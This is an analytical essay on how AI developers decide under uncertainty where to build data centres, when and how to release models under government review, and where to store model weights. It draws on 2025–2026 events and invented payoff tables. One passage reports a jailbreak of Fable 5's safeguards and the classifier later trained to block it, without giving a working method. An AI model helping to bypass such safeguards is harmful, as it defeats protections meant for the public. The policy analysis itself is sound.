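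Studies from outside AI suggest that companies wait when they face uncertainty, but they don't show whether waiting was profitable. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* finds that US manufacturing firms invest less when uncertainty is greater, as theories of irreversible investment predict. Stokey cites research by Julio and Yook, who found that firms in many countries invest much less in election years.

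### When rivals won't wait

Stokey's firm can wait because nobody else can take its projects. She notes that if several investors could use the same project immediately, they would race to be first instead of waiting. Data centre sites are probably somewhere in between, because a developer may have an exclusive offer on one site but its rivals also want power and chips.

In a 1985 paper, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed such a race between two identical firms. Each can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time, and each sees immediately when the other has adopted it. The first to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. If one firm plans to adopt on the date that would suit it best without competition, the other can gain by adopting slightly earlier, which gives the first a reason to adopt earlier still. This continues until adopting early costs so much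 more that going first is worth no more than going second. If being first brings only a small advantage, however, both firms may wait and adopt together.

Steven Grenadier, a finance professor, later combined this reasoning with real options, partly to explain overbuilding in property markets. In his models, each new building lowers the rent every owner can charge, so owners worry that others will build first. Waiting is worth less as the number of competitors grows, and when there are many, firms build almost whenever the average profit is positive.

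In the siting example, a rival might also take the foreign site while the developer waits. The developer would then have to build at home, which is worth 4.5 billion on average instead of 8.9 billion. Each 10 percentage points of that risk therefore reduces the value of waiting by about 0.44 billion. If the other costs of delay are only 1 billion, waiting is clearly worthwhile without competition, but it stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing the site exceeds about 41%.

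The developer could also pay the landlord to hold the site for a year. If other delay costs are still 1 billion, waiting with the site secured is worth 1.8 billion before the landlord's fee. If the chance of losing the site without a deal is 50%, the developer should wait if the fee is less than 1.8 billion and build abroad now otherwise. Landlords with plenty of other customers may well charge more.

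## Where to train: what a developer gains and loses by waiting

Paying to hold a site for a year makes sense only if the developer learns something that could change its decision, and learns it before it needs the capacity. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI put off or reconsidered large computing sites in Britain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The main dangers were expensive power in Britain, missiles in the Gulf and elections in the United States, and OpenAI learned much more about some of these by waiting than about others.

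### What takes years and what can move

Data centres are fairly quick to build, but supplying their power often takes longer. Builders in the Emirates began work in 2025 on a one-gigawatt cluster, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and expected the first 200 megawatts to come online in 2026, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), Jesse Marks points out that large projects can need new power plants and transmission lines, which take considerably longer to develop than the data centres. For OpenAI's Project Camellia in Georgia, the local utility would deliver 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032.

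News has to arrive early to be useful. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 1 November 2026) estimated that builders had started about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts of datacenter capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading US states. It forecast that the country would add another 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and builders had not started most of it. A new rule at the end of 2026 could therefore still change many plans for 2028 but few for 2027.

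A developer can't undo its spending on preparing land, connecting power and putting up buildings. It may be able to sell the site, but the price depends on why it is selling. If only its own plans have changed, other companies will want a site with a working power connection. If a war has begun, or the site still needs a permit that the state has stopped issuing, buyers face the same problem and will offer less. But a freeze on permits can raise the value of a finished site, because competitors can't build new ones.

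Chips are usually the largest cost. The developer can move them, but exporting them may require a licence, and they lose value while idle. How far a lease binds the developer depends on its exit terms. A developer that hasn't signed a lease has spent very little it can't recover, because the landlord is paying for the building.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a plan for AI data centres in Britain, during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. It paused the plan in April 2026, citing regulation and energy costs.

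Power prices are closer to a risk in Knight's sense than to deep uncertainty. Years of prices are on record, and large users can often buy power ahead at a fixed price. A developer that weighed scenarios by probability could have used a fairly well-founded range of prices in September 2025 to decide then whether Britain was worth it, although it would have had to guess about regulation. A worst-case planner would have refused any lease that left it paying the market price for power. Analysts using robust decision making would have asked what power price would make a site elsewhere better, then looked for a smaller first phase that would still be worthwhile at that price.

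Waiting was least useful here because British electricity had been expensive for years, and seven months were unlikely to change that. A pause until a particular ruling, such as one on who pays for grid connections, would have been easier to defend, but OpenAI does not seem to have published what power price or rule change would lead it to restart the project.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge OpenAI's decision to pause, because it is unclear what the company had committed to. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a July newspaper investigation which found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement. An earlier investigation had found that the planned supercomputer site was a scaffolding yard with no evidence of construction. If OpenAI had spent almost nothing, it lost almost nothing by pausing, whether or not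 its reasons were good. Outsiders also can't tell what the British capacity would have earned.

Microsoft withdrew from a project in Britain despite what looks like a firmer commitment. It had agreed to be the main customer of a data centre, valued at £2 billion, that the British company Nscale planned at Loughton, near London (Ingham 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Nscale expected to open with 50 megawatts in early 2027. Grid officials then told it not to expect power until the 2030s, and Microsoft pulled out in October 2026 (Patrizio 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Nscale says it is still committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power.

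The grid operator's revised date was useful news, but a tenant can sign before getting such news and still benefit from it if the lease has a break clause that applies when power is late.

### The Gulf strikes and the Emirati campus

In May 2025 Emirati leaders announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually use 20% of the capacity. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirates' national security adviser, leads the project, and its first phase costs $30 billion. In return for advanced American chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres for Stargate, OpenAI's joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank.

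The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Emirates and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that this was the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre.

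A forecaster who counted such strikes in 2025 would therefore have found none. Counting attacks on Gulf oil sites, such as the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq plant, would have given a higher figure. In the siting example, building abroad beats building at home if the chance of a cut-off is below about 28%. Few forecasters would have put the chance of war damage that high, so weighing the outcomes by probability would likely have favoured signing.

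Maximin would have favoured staying out, but only if the planners had put an attack on their list of scenarios. Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens, so some planners might have left that scenario out. Planners who tested the project against a wide range of scenarios would have had a good chance of noticing two weaknesses. The whole project was on one campus of 10 square miles, and the campus was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In April, Iran's armed forces published a map of the site and warned that it was a potential target.

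In 2025 an advocate of delay had no scheduled decision to wait for. But G42 was building anyway, so unless another tenant took the space, OpenAI risked little by waiting beyond some of its bargaining power. It was in a much better position than the developer in the siting example, which loses 4 billion dollars by waiting because nobody builds in the meantime.

After March, OpenAI could learn a lot about how large the loss from an attack would be. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon already expected a "prolonged" recovery. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operations again that month, and cruise missiles later hit the site. By September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon was telling customers to move their data elsewhere and had given no date for finishing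 repairs. A developer that had allowed for an outage of a month or two would by then have had to assume more than six months.

The Emirates responded by revising the plan, according to six people who spoke to Reuters in September. Four of them said a network of sites across the country would probably replace the single campus. Officials were also considering underground buildings, air defences and backup power. The first phase would continue with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or timing.

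This is close to what robust decision making recommends, but Amazon's experience suggests a limit. Amazon divides its Emirati operations into three "availability zones", groups of data centres meant to keep running if another group fails. After the strikes, two zones were badly impaired and the third worked normally apart from some indirect effects, according to the company's statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Spreading sites across the Emirates therefore helps against a single strike, but less against a war in which Iran can aim at several places, and not at all against an export rule that covers the whole country.

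OpenAI had still not signed its lease in September, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by MSN as *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The siting example illustrates what the freedom to build elsewhere could be worth. Suppose the war raises a developer's estimate of the chance of a cut-off from 10% to 40%. If it has not signed, it can build at home, which is worth 2.3 billion more on average than the foreign site it would otherwise be tied to.

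The delay doesn't show that OpenAI foresaw the war, though. The lease had already gone unsigned for nine months when the war began, so the strikes can explain only part of the delay. Reuters also reported no strike on the campus itself, and a signed lease might have cost OpenAI nothing so far. A war within a year of the announcement is evidence against forecasts that put the chance close to zero, but it does little to show whether 15% or 30% was the better estimate.

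### American limits on data centres

Building data centres in the United States became harder in the same months. Marks cites a survey in which opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Texas, the largest US market, began auditing its queue for grid connections on 3 August 2026 and froze environmental permits for data centres on 21 September. On 9 October Oregon extended its freeze to air and water permits, until July 2027.

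On 3 November voters in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas elected governors who had promised to stop or pause data centre construction. The winners in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reports that about 40% of the country's pending capacity is in states where new governors made such promises. Voters had also approved, or were on track to approve, 46 local measures that hold up development, including at least 17 outright bans on large data centres.

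OpenAI has large plans in several of these states. In August it announced an agreement to develop about 8 gigawatts in Ohio by 2032, and it has projects in Texas and Georgia. The day after the election, its executives discussed revising the capacity they expected to have in 2027, according to another Wall Street Journal report summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). They announced no cuts or delays. Two days later the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the US expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

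A developer could have found usable odds more easily in this case than in the other two. In August, ABC News' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026) reported that more governors were turning against data centres. Before the vote, The Information's *Candidates Backing Data Center Pauses Could Win* reported that candidates backing data centre pauses could win up to 15 governorships. The results still seem to have surprised investors, since the S&P 500 fell more than 4% two days after the vote.

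The election also had a known date, like the tax reform in Stokey's model, so a developer might have waited for the result. In Ohio, a developer could have learned little from it, because both candidates for governor supported a pause. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott could have reopened permitting soon after the grid operator's audit, due on 10 December, while Gina Hinojosa, who beat him, had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new rules. Barkin and colleagues calculated that her moratorium could keep permits frozen for five to nine months longer than a December restart would.

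Waiting for a result like that carries a risk that the siting table leaves out. Pauses on new construction often spare projects that already have their approvals. In September, SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts in areas with local restrictions faced delay. Most of the rest had legal protection or didn't need the affected approval until the pause ended. A developer that waits to see whether a state will stop issuing permits may be one of the few without one.

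Suppose home limits in the siting example exempted sites already under construction, so that building at home still paid 6 billion under those limits instead of 1 billion. Building at home would then pay 6 billion in every scenario, and waiting, which pays 6, 5 or 2 billion depending on the scenario, could never do better. Building abroad would beat building at home only if the chance of a cut-off were below about 21%, down from 28% without the exemption. A developer that expects such an exemption therefore has a reason to start building at home early. It has no similar reason in the Gulf, since starting early doesn't protect a site from missiles.

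A worst-case planner would have had trouble finding anywhere safe. Marks describes American companies looking abroad because of opposition at home, and Gulf states offering to take them in. But the Gulf had just become a target. The siting table treats home limits and a foreign cut-off as alternatives, but in 2026 developers faced some of both. In a fourth scenario combining them, building at home would score 1, building abroad −8 and splitting −3.5. Waiting would score −3, because the best site left after a year would be worth only 1 and the delay subtracts 4. The maximin choice would then be to build at home immediately, because waiting is cautious only if a good site will still be available afterwards.

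A robust plan would have been to build a campus that most governors could accept. Barkin and colleagues distinguish candidates who want conditions from those who want pauses. Developers can meet conditions by paying for grid upgrades or changing their cooling systems, but they can't buy a permit from a state that has stopped issuing them. On 5 November, OpenAI made promises that address conditions. It promised to pay the full energy and infrastructure costs of future campuses that it owns and operates, and to publish their water and electricity use. Its agreement in Georgia also lets the utility cut OpenAI's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts, nearly a third of the total, when demand is high.

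Other companies are trying to reduce the number of approvals they need. Hess (2026) reports in *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* that Nvidia is turning to refitting small existing facilities. This probably puts less money at risk at any one site, though small buildings are less suited to training the largest models.

Nobody can judge these choices by their results yet. The new governors take office in January 2027, and some may settle for conditions. If the Texas freeze lasts a year, it will show how much developers without a permit there lost, but not whether they should have expected that in August.

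### Pausing or cancelling

A sceptic could say that "keeping options open" is only a polite name for cancelling. Companies do have reasons to avoid announcing a cancellation. Cancelling a project that was part of a state visit offends the host government and may worry investors, while a company can extend a pause until people lose interest.

Waiting is valuable in the siting example only because the developer will build abroad if the news is good. If it would build at home whatever it learned, its payoffs after waiting a year would be 2, −3 and 2 billion, each 4 billion lower than if it had built at home immediately. The sceptic's complaint applies to a pause that no news could end, but a developer that cancels after bad news, as Microsoft did at Loughton, has made proper use of waiting.

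A developer that plans to return to a site will usually pay to keep it available, for example by paying the landlord a fee or keeping permits current. It can also say what news it is waiting for, and it won't have bought the same capacity elsewhere. The table applies some of these signs to OpenAI's decisions.

| Sign | Stargate UK | Emirati campus | American sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the site | No public sign of spending; a key site apparently not visited | Landlord building; no lease by September 2026 | Development agreement in Ohio; power agreement in Georgia |
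| Stated condition for going ahead | Regulation and energy costs, without a threshold | None made public | Not paused |
| Later behaviour | No reported restart | Other deals in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 | Finance chief says expansion will continue |

Stargate UK looks the most like a cancellation, or like a project that was never firm enough to cancel. It could also be called a free option for OpenAI, but if OpenAI paid nothing to hold the site, nobody had much reason to keep it for them. The American projects look the least like cancellations, since OpenAI has agreements with other parties there and says it is continuing.

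The Emirati campus is harder to classify. On 2 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one with G42 and the state oil company to use OpenAI's software across the oil company's operations. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) notes that OpenAI was also seeking Gulf investors for a very large funding round. A company raising money in Abu Dhabi has good reason to stay on friendly terms whether or not it plans to rent space there, so the agreements are weak evidence about the lease. If OpenAI paid a fee to reserve part of the first phase, that would be much stronger evidence that it is still waiting. If G42 leased OpenAI's share to another tenant, OpenAI would no longer be waiting.

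## Where and when to release a model: rules that react to the developer

Officials who decide whether a model may stay on the market watch what its developer does and may respond to it. By contrast, Iran's attack on the Gulf and the election of a new Texas governor did not depend on what OpenAI did about its leases. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a government request to launch its next model to about 20 companies instead of the public.

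### From voluntary review to a forced shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and shared it only with selected partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House prepared an executive order on such models and invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

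The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to designate some models as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. The 30-day limit applies to the release to partners, so the public might wait longer. The order also states that nothing in the section setting out these measures authorises a mandatory licence for releasing models.

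Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The next day the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

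According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview with around 20 companies on 26 June, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

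The White House finished the voluntary framework around 1 August but has not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government responded on 30 October by withholding every record it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists what outsiders still didn't know in October, such as which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

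### Two accounts of the shutdown

Anthropic says it did what a careful developer should. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of safeguard testing before the launch, some of it with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the security concern. It understood the jailbreak to be a request that the model read some code and fix the flaws, and it found that other public models could find the same flaws without one. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection.

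According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking says that if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, "this would have never happened". But a source at Anthropic says that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat.

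The accounts conflict over whether Anthropic refused to fix anything, but they agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down before issuing the directive, and that Anthropic kept the models up. If the officials' version is right, the company could have avoided the directive by acting differently that afternoon. Officials have a reason to give that version, since it blames Anthropic. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic could have met that condition with a pause but not with a quick fix.

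Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The framework did not yet exist, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have followed it. A full 30-day review before a 9 June release would have had to start more than three weeks before Trump signed the order.

It is also unclear how much warning Anthropic had. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the industry could not reasonably have expected export controls on a released model. But Axios reported that the administration had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said it revoked that access without needing a threat. If the administration did make the threat, it was the kind of signpost a developer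 should monitor.

### A European rule with published dates

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

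These duties apply to uses of AI, so they don't determine whether a developer may release a frontier model. They are an example of rules that one company's conduct barely affects. The industry as a whole can lobby for a delay, but no single launch will move the date, so a developer can treat the date as an ordinary uncertainty and plan for a few possible dates. A published rule can still change, though. The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline, and companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to.

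### When the odds depend on the act

The siting example assumed that the developer's choice doesn't change how likely each scenario is. In a release decision, that assumption can lead to the wrong answer, as this invented case shows, again in billions of dollars.

| Option | Officials leave the model alone | Officials force its withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 10 | −3 |
| Government review first | 8 | −5 |

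Review costs the developer 2 billion in either column because it delays sales, so releasing at once pays more whatever officials do. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, the developer can choose on this basis without knowing the odds, but only if its choice doesn't change them, as the example of the businessman and the mayoral election showed.

Suppose officials would force a withdrawal 40% of the time if the developer released at once, but only 10% of the time if it went through review. Releasing at once then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−3) = 4.8 billion, and review has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−5) = 6.7 billion. Review is the better choice, even though it is worth less than immediate release whether or not officials force a withdrawal.

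A forced withdrawal costs the developer 13 billion under either option, so each percentage point that review takes off the chance of withdrawal is worth 0.13 billion. Review repays its cost if it lowers that chance by more than about 15 points. A fall from 90% to 70% is worth as much as a fall from 25% to 5%, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the overall odds of a crackdown, only how much its own conduct changes them.

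Unfortunately, we can learn little about that from the events of June. Fable 5 lasted three days despite weeks of testing with the government, while GPT-5.6 reached the public soon after a government-approved preview. The companies also differed in other ways. Anthropic had been in a legal and political fight with the Defense Department since February, and officials told Axios that they found the company hard to deal with.

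A longer record could also easily mislead a developer about the effect of review. Suppose officials force withdrawals on 40% of releases by companies they distrust and 10% of releases by companies they trust, and review makes no difference to either rate. If trusted companies choose review and distrusted ones don't, the recorded withdrawal rate will be 10% with review and 40% without it. A distrusted company that chose review because of that record would still face a 40% chance of withdrawal. Its expected value would be 2.8 billion, compared with 4.8 billion for releasing at once. The developer needs to know how review would change its own chance of withdrawal, which it may not be able to infer from the rate among reviewed companies.

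### What each approach has to change

Averaging needs only the fix already shown, which is to give each option its own set of odds. The other approaches are harder to fix because they use payoffs without odds. In the two-column table, both maximin and minimax regret favour releasing at once, because its worst payoff is −3 against −5 and it has no regret in either column. A developer who used either rule to be careful would therefore choose the option most likely to provoke officials.

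The developer can fix this by making each column describe how officials respond to what developers do, instead of the final outcome. The next table does this and adds a third option, staged release, which starts with a few vetted users. A halt is assumed to do less damage at that stage because few customers depend on the model.

| Option | Officials leave all models alone | Officials withdraw only unreviewed models | Officials withdraw the model regardless |
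|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 10 | −3 | −3 |
| Government review first | 8 | 8 | −5 |
| Staged release | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If the columns have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, officials withdraw the model 40% of the time after an immediate release and 10% of the time after review, as before. Immediate release still has an expected value of 4.8 billion and release after review 6.7 billion, while staged release is worth 6.1 billion. But the developer can now use the same probabilities for every option, and no option is best in every column.

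Maximin now favours staged release, whose worst payoff is 1. Minimax regret also favours it, since its greatest regret is 3, compared with 6 for review and 11 for releasing at once. The choice between staging and review depends mainly on the third column, in which officials withdraw the model regardless. If the probabilities of the first two columns stay in a ratio of 2 to 1, staging has a higher expected value than review once the probability of the third exceeds about 18%. A company on bad terms with the government would therefore do well to stage its releases.

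These rules still depend on which columns the planners include. Someone might add a column in which officials withdraw only models they have reviewed, because review draws their attention to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. If staged release also scored 1 there, its greatest regret would rise from 3 to 9. Staged release would still be the choice, but by a smaller margin over releasing at once.

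Analysts using robust decision making should include officials' reactions in the simulation. A simulation of a river delta can treat sea-level rise as unaffected by the plan, but a simulation of AI releases has to vary what officials notice, whom they listen to and how long they wait before acting. It should also include complaints from rivals and partners, since at least five companies besides Amazon called officials about Fable in June. The resulting plan would include a way to pause or patch an AI model within hours.

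The case for delay depends partly on what the developer will learn by waiting. Officials may not react until they see the model, so a developer that quietly holds it back learns little about how they will respond. Submitting the model for review can provide that information. If review reliably revealed whether officials would object, the developer could cancel a launch they opposed and lose only the 2 billion cost of delay instead of 5 billion, which would raise the value of review from 6.7 billion to 7.0 billion. A developer can also learn from how officials treat its competitors. When OpenAI launched its preview two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, it already knew what officials were prepared to do.

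### Staging, regions, review and open weights

OpenAI used its staged release to test safeguards as well as to satisfy the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company wanted to see whether the safeguards would block legitimate users' ordinary work. According to The Information, Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible. The broad launch got clearance 12 days after the preview began, a fairly short delay.

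But officials can still restrict a staged release. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of partners, and the June directive covered it anyway. The government did restore access for some of those partners several days before it allowed Fable to return, which suggests that a small, known group of users is easier to clear than the general public.

Releasing a model in some regions first can work when each region's rules apply only there. A developer unsure about a European duty could launch elsewhere and add Europe later. This offered Anthropic no protection in June, because the directive restricted access by nationality, not location. A company able to verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans, so a verification system is a sort of real option, worth paying for in advance. But verification might not have been enough. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI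 model disappear* argues that the government wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export controls because it knew that Anthropic would have to shut it down. If so, officials might have found another way to remove it.

Regional plans can also conflict. The day before Trump signed the order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic that gives the Commission access to Mythos, PPC Land reported. Conner asks whether the secret framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments. If a developer promises access to one government, another could object.

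Review before release gives officials a chance to object while few customers depend on the model, but it delays the release. Since June, Anthropic has committed to giving government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside the testers. It has also proposed a shared scale that scores jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If officials adopted such a scale and said which score would lead them to act, developers would have a written threshold instead of only a phone call, as in June.

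Open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, is the only one of the four that nobody can reverse. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The developer also gives up the remedy Anthropic used in June, when it trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) and blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. Users who run the model on their own computers can leave out such a classifier.

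Open release may nevertheless look attractive to a company worried about officials. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose developers don't publish their code. Thorlin argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. And an order to withdraw a model achieves little once thousands of people have copies.

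Suppose publishing the weights pays 4 billion in all three columns, since officials can't take that money away. Maximin is meant for cautious people, but it now selects open release, the only irreversible option, because 4 billion is higher than the worst payoff of any other option.

This table, like the siting table, counts only the developer's own money. If the developer adds a column in which criminals use the model to do damage that it values at 30 billion, open release pays −26 billion there and maximin rejects it. Without that column, the developer would count immunity from recall only as a benefit, though it is also the main danger. Officials can see this danger too, and if they can act only before publication, they have more reason to step in early. The low chance of interference may therefore not last once open models reach the level of Mythos.

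### Does deferring invite arbitrary rules?

Many commentators of differing politics think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the executive order, in effect, an involuntary preapproval regime. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that secret rules would let a president hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's. Transformer accepts that dangerous models may need licences, but objects that officials acted after the release, with no agreed threshold.

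Every company that goes along with such a system makes it easier to run. In the invented example, review gains the developer 1.9 billion compared with releasing at once. But if the developer expects nine more releases, and complying now makes officials' demands cost an extra 0.25 billion each time, it loses 2.25 billion later. It should then refuse review, even though review is better for this release alone. Companies that already know the rules may not mind such a system. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

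Refusing can also make the rules worse. After Anthropic kept its models available, it received the harshest order any AI company had faced, and the framework that followed was still secret. One company's resistance also does little to stop a practice its rivals accept, yet that company bears the full consequences of resisting. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the industry than to one developer deciding about one model.

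Courts offer developers less protection than they might seem to. Just Security argued in June that judges would quickly block any mandatory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. But the directive to Anthropic relied on export control law, and the models were back within three weeks, probably sooner than a court would have reached a final ruling. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic couldn't challenge the directive, although it might well have won. He also thinks there was no real jailbreak and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway. These views are consistent because a developer's payoff depends on what officials will do, and they can force a withdrawal whether or not their concern is justified.

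The more practical course is to comply with a particular request while making it harder for officials to make such requests routinely. OpenAI announced that the government had requested the limit on GPT-5.6, called the limit a short-term step and said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Anthropic obeyed the directive, published its objections and asked for a statutory process. Publicity at least lets other companies, courts and legislators see what officials asked for, but it had not led to a public rule by November, when the government was still withholding all 30 records.

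Some of this secrecy has a plausible purpose, since publishing a test of hacking ability might help developers train models to pass it, or show attackers what the government fears. These risks don't explain why officials can't publish the steps of the review, how long each takes or how a developer can appeal.

A developer that defers to officials can keep checking whether deference is working by recording how long they take to clear each model. It can compare this with how they treat models of similar ability from companies that pushed back. If cooperative companies wait just as long and have to withdraw their models just as often, review isn't lowering the chance of a withdrawal, and the developer has no commercial reason to submit to it.

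## Where to keep model weights: which loss to guard against

In June 2026, officials forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5, then let it return after 19 days. If thieves had copied its weights instead, the loss would have been permanent.

A developer can also lose access to its own model if a war, a power failure or a government seizure closes every site that holds the weights. The drone strikes in the Gulf closed several data centres at once. Laws can cause a third kind of loss by stopping a developer from moving weights across a border or serving users on the other side.

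Protecting against one of these losses often makes another more likely. A copy on a second continent keeps the service running if the home site fails, but gives thieves and governments another target. If every copy is at the home site, one fire or power cut can stop the service everywhere.

### What extra copies cost

As an invented example, suppose each site has a 2% chance per year of having the weights stolen and a 10% chance of an outage that lasts most of the year. If the sites are independent, keeping copies at n sites gives a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of at least one theft that year and a 0.1ⁿ chance that every site has such an outage.

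| Copies | Theft from at least one site | Every site out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.01% |

Each extra copy of the weights raises the chance of theft by almost 2 percentage points. The second copy lowers the chance of losing access by 9 points, but the third lowers it by only 0.9. On average, a second copy is worthwhile if a theft would do less than about 4.6 times as much harm as a year without access, and a third only if a theft would do less than about half as much harm as that year.

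The chance of theft also grows over time, and unlike an outage, a theft is permanent. Over three years, the chance is 5.9% with one copy and 16.6% with three. This matters less for a model that will be out of date by then.

Sites do not fail independently. Suppose that 2 of the 10 percentage points of outage risk at each site come from a regional war that would close all the sites together. The chance of losing access to all three copies would then be 2.1%, compared with 0.1% if the sites failed independently. With two copies it would be 2.7%, so the third copy helps little. The developer can reduce this shared risk by putting the copies in different regions, but it then has to move weights across more borders.

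A developer usually runs the same software everywhere, so one flaw can expose every copy of the weights. If half of each site's 2% theft risk comes from a flaw common to all of them, the chance of at least one theft with three copies is about 4.0%, compared with 5.9% if the risks were independent. The chance is lower because thefts tend to happen together. Since one theft is enough to do the damage, assuming independence overstates the theft risk of extra copies. It also understates the risk of losing them all. But a thief who knows that one flaw opens three sites has more reason to look for it, which may raise each site's theft risk above 2%.

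The 2% figure is hard to check against experience. A developer knows when a site is down, but it may never find out that someone copied its weights, so having no known thefts is weak evidence of good security.

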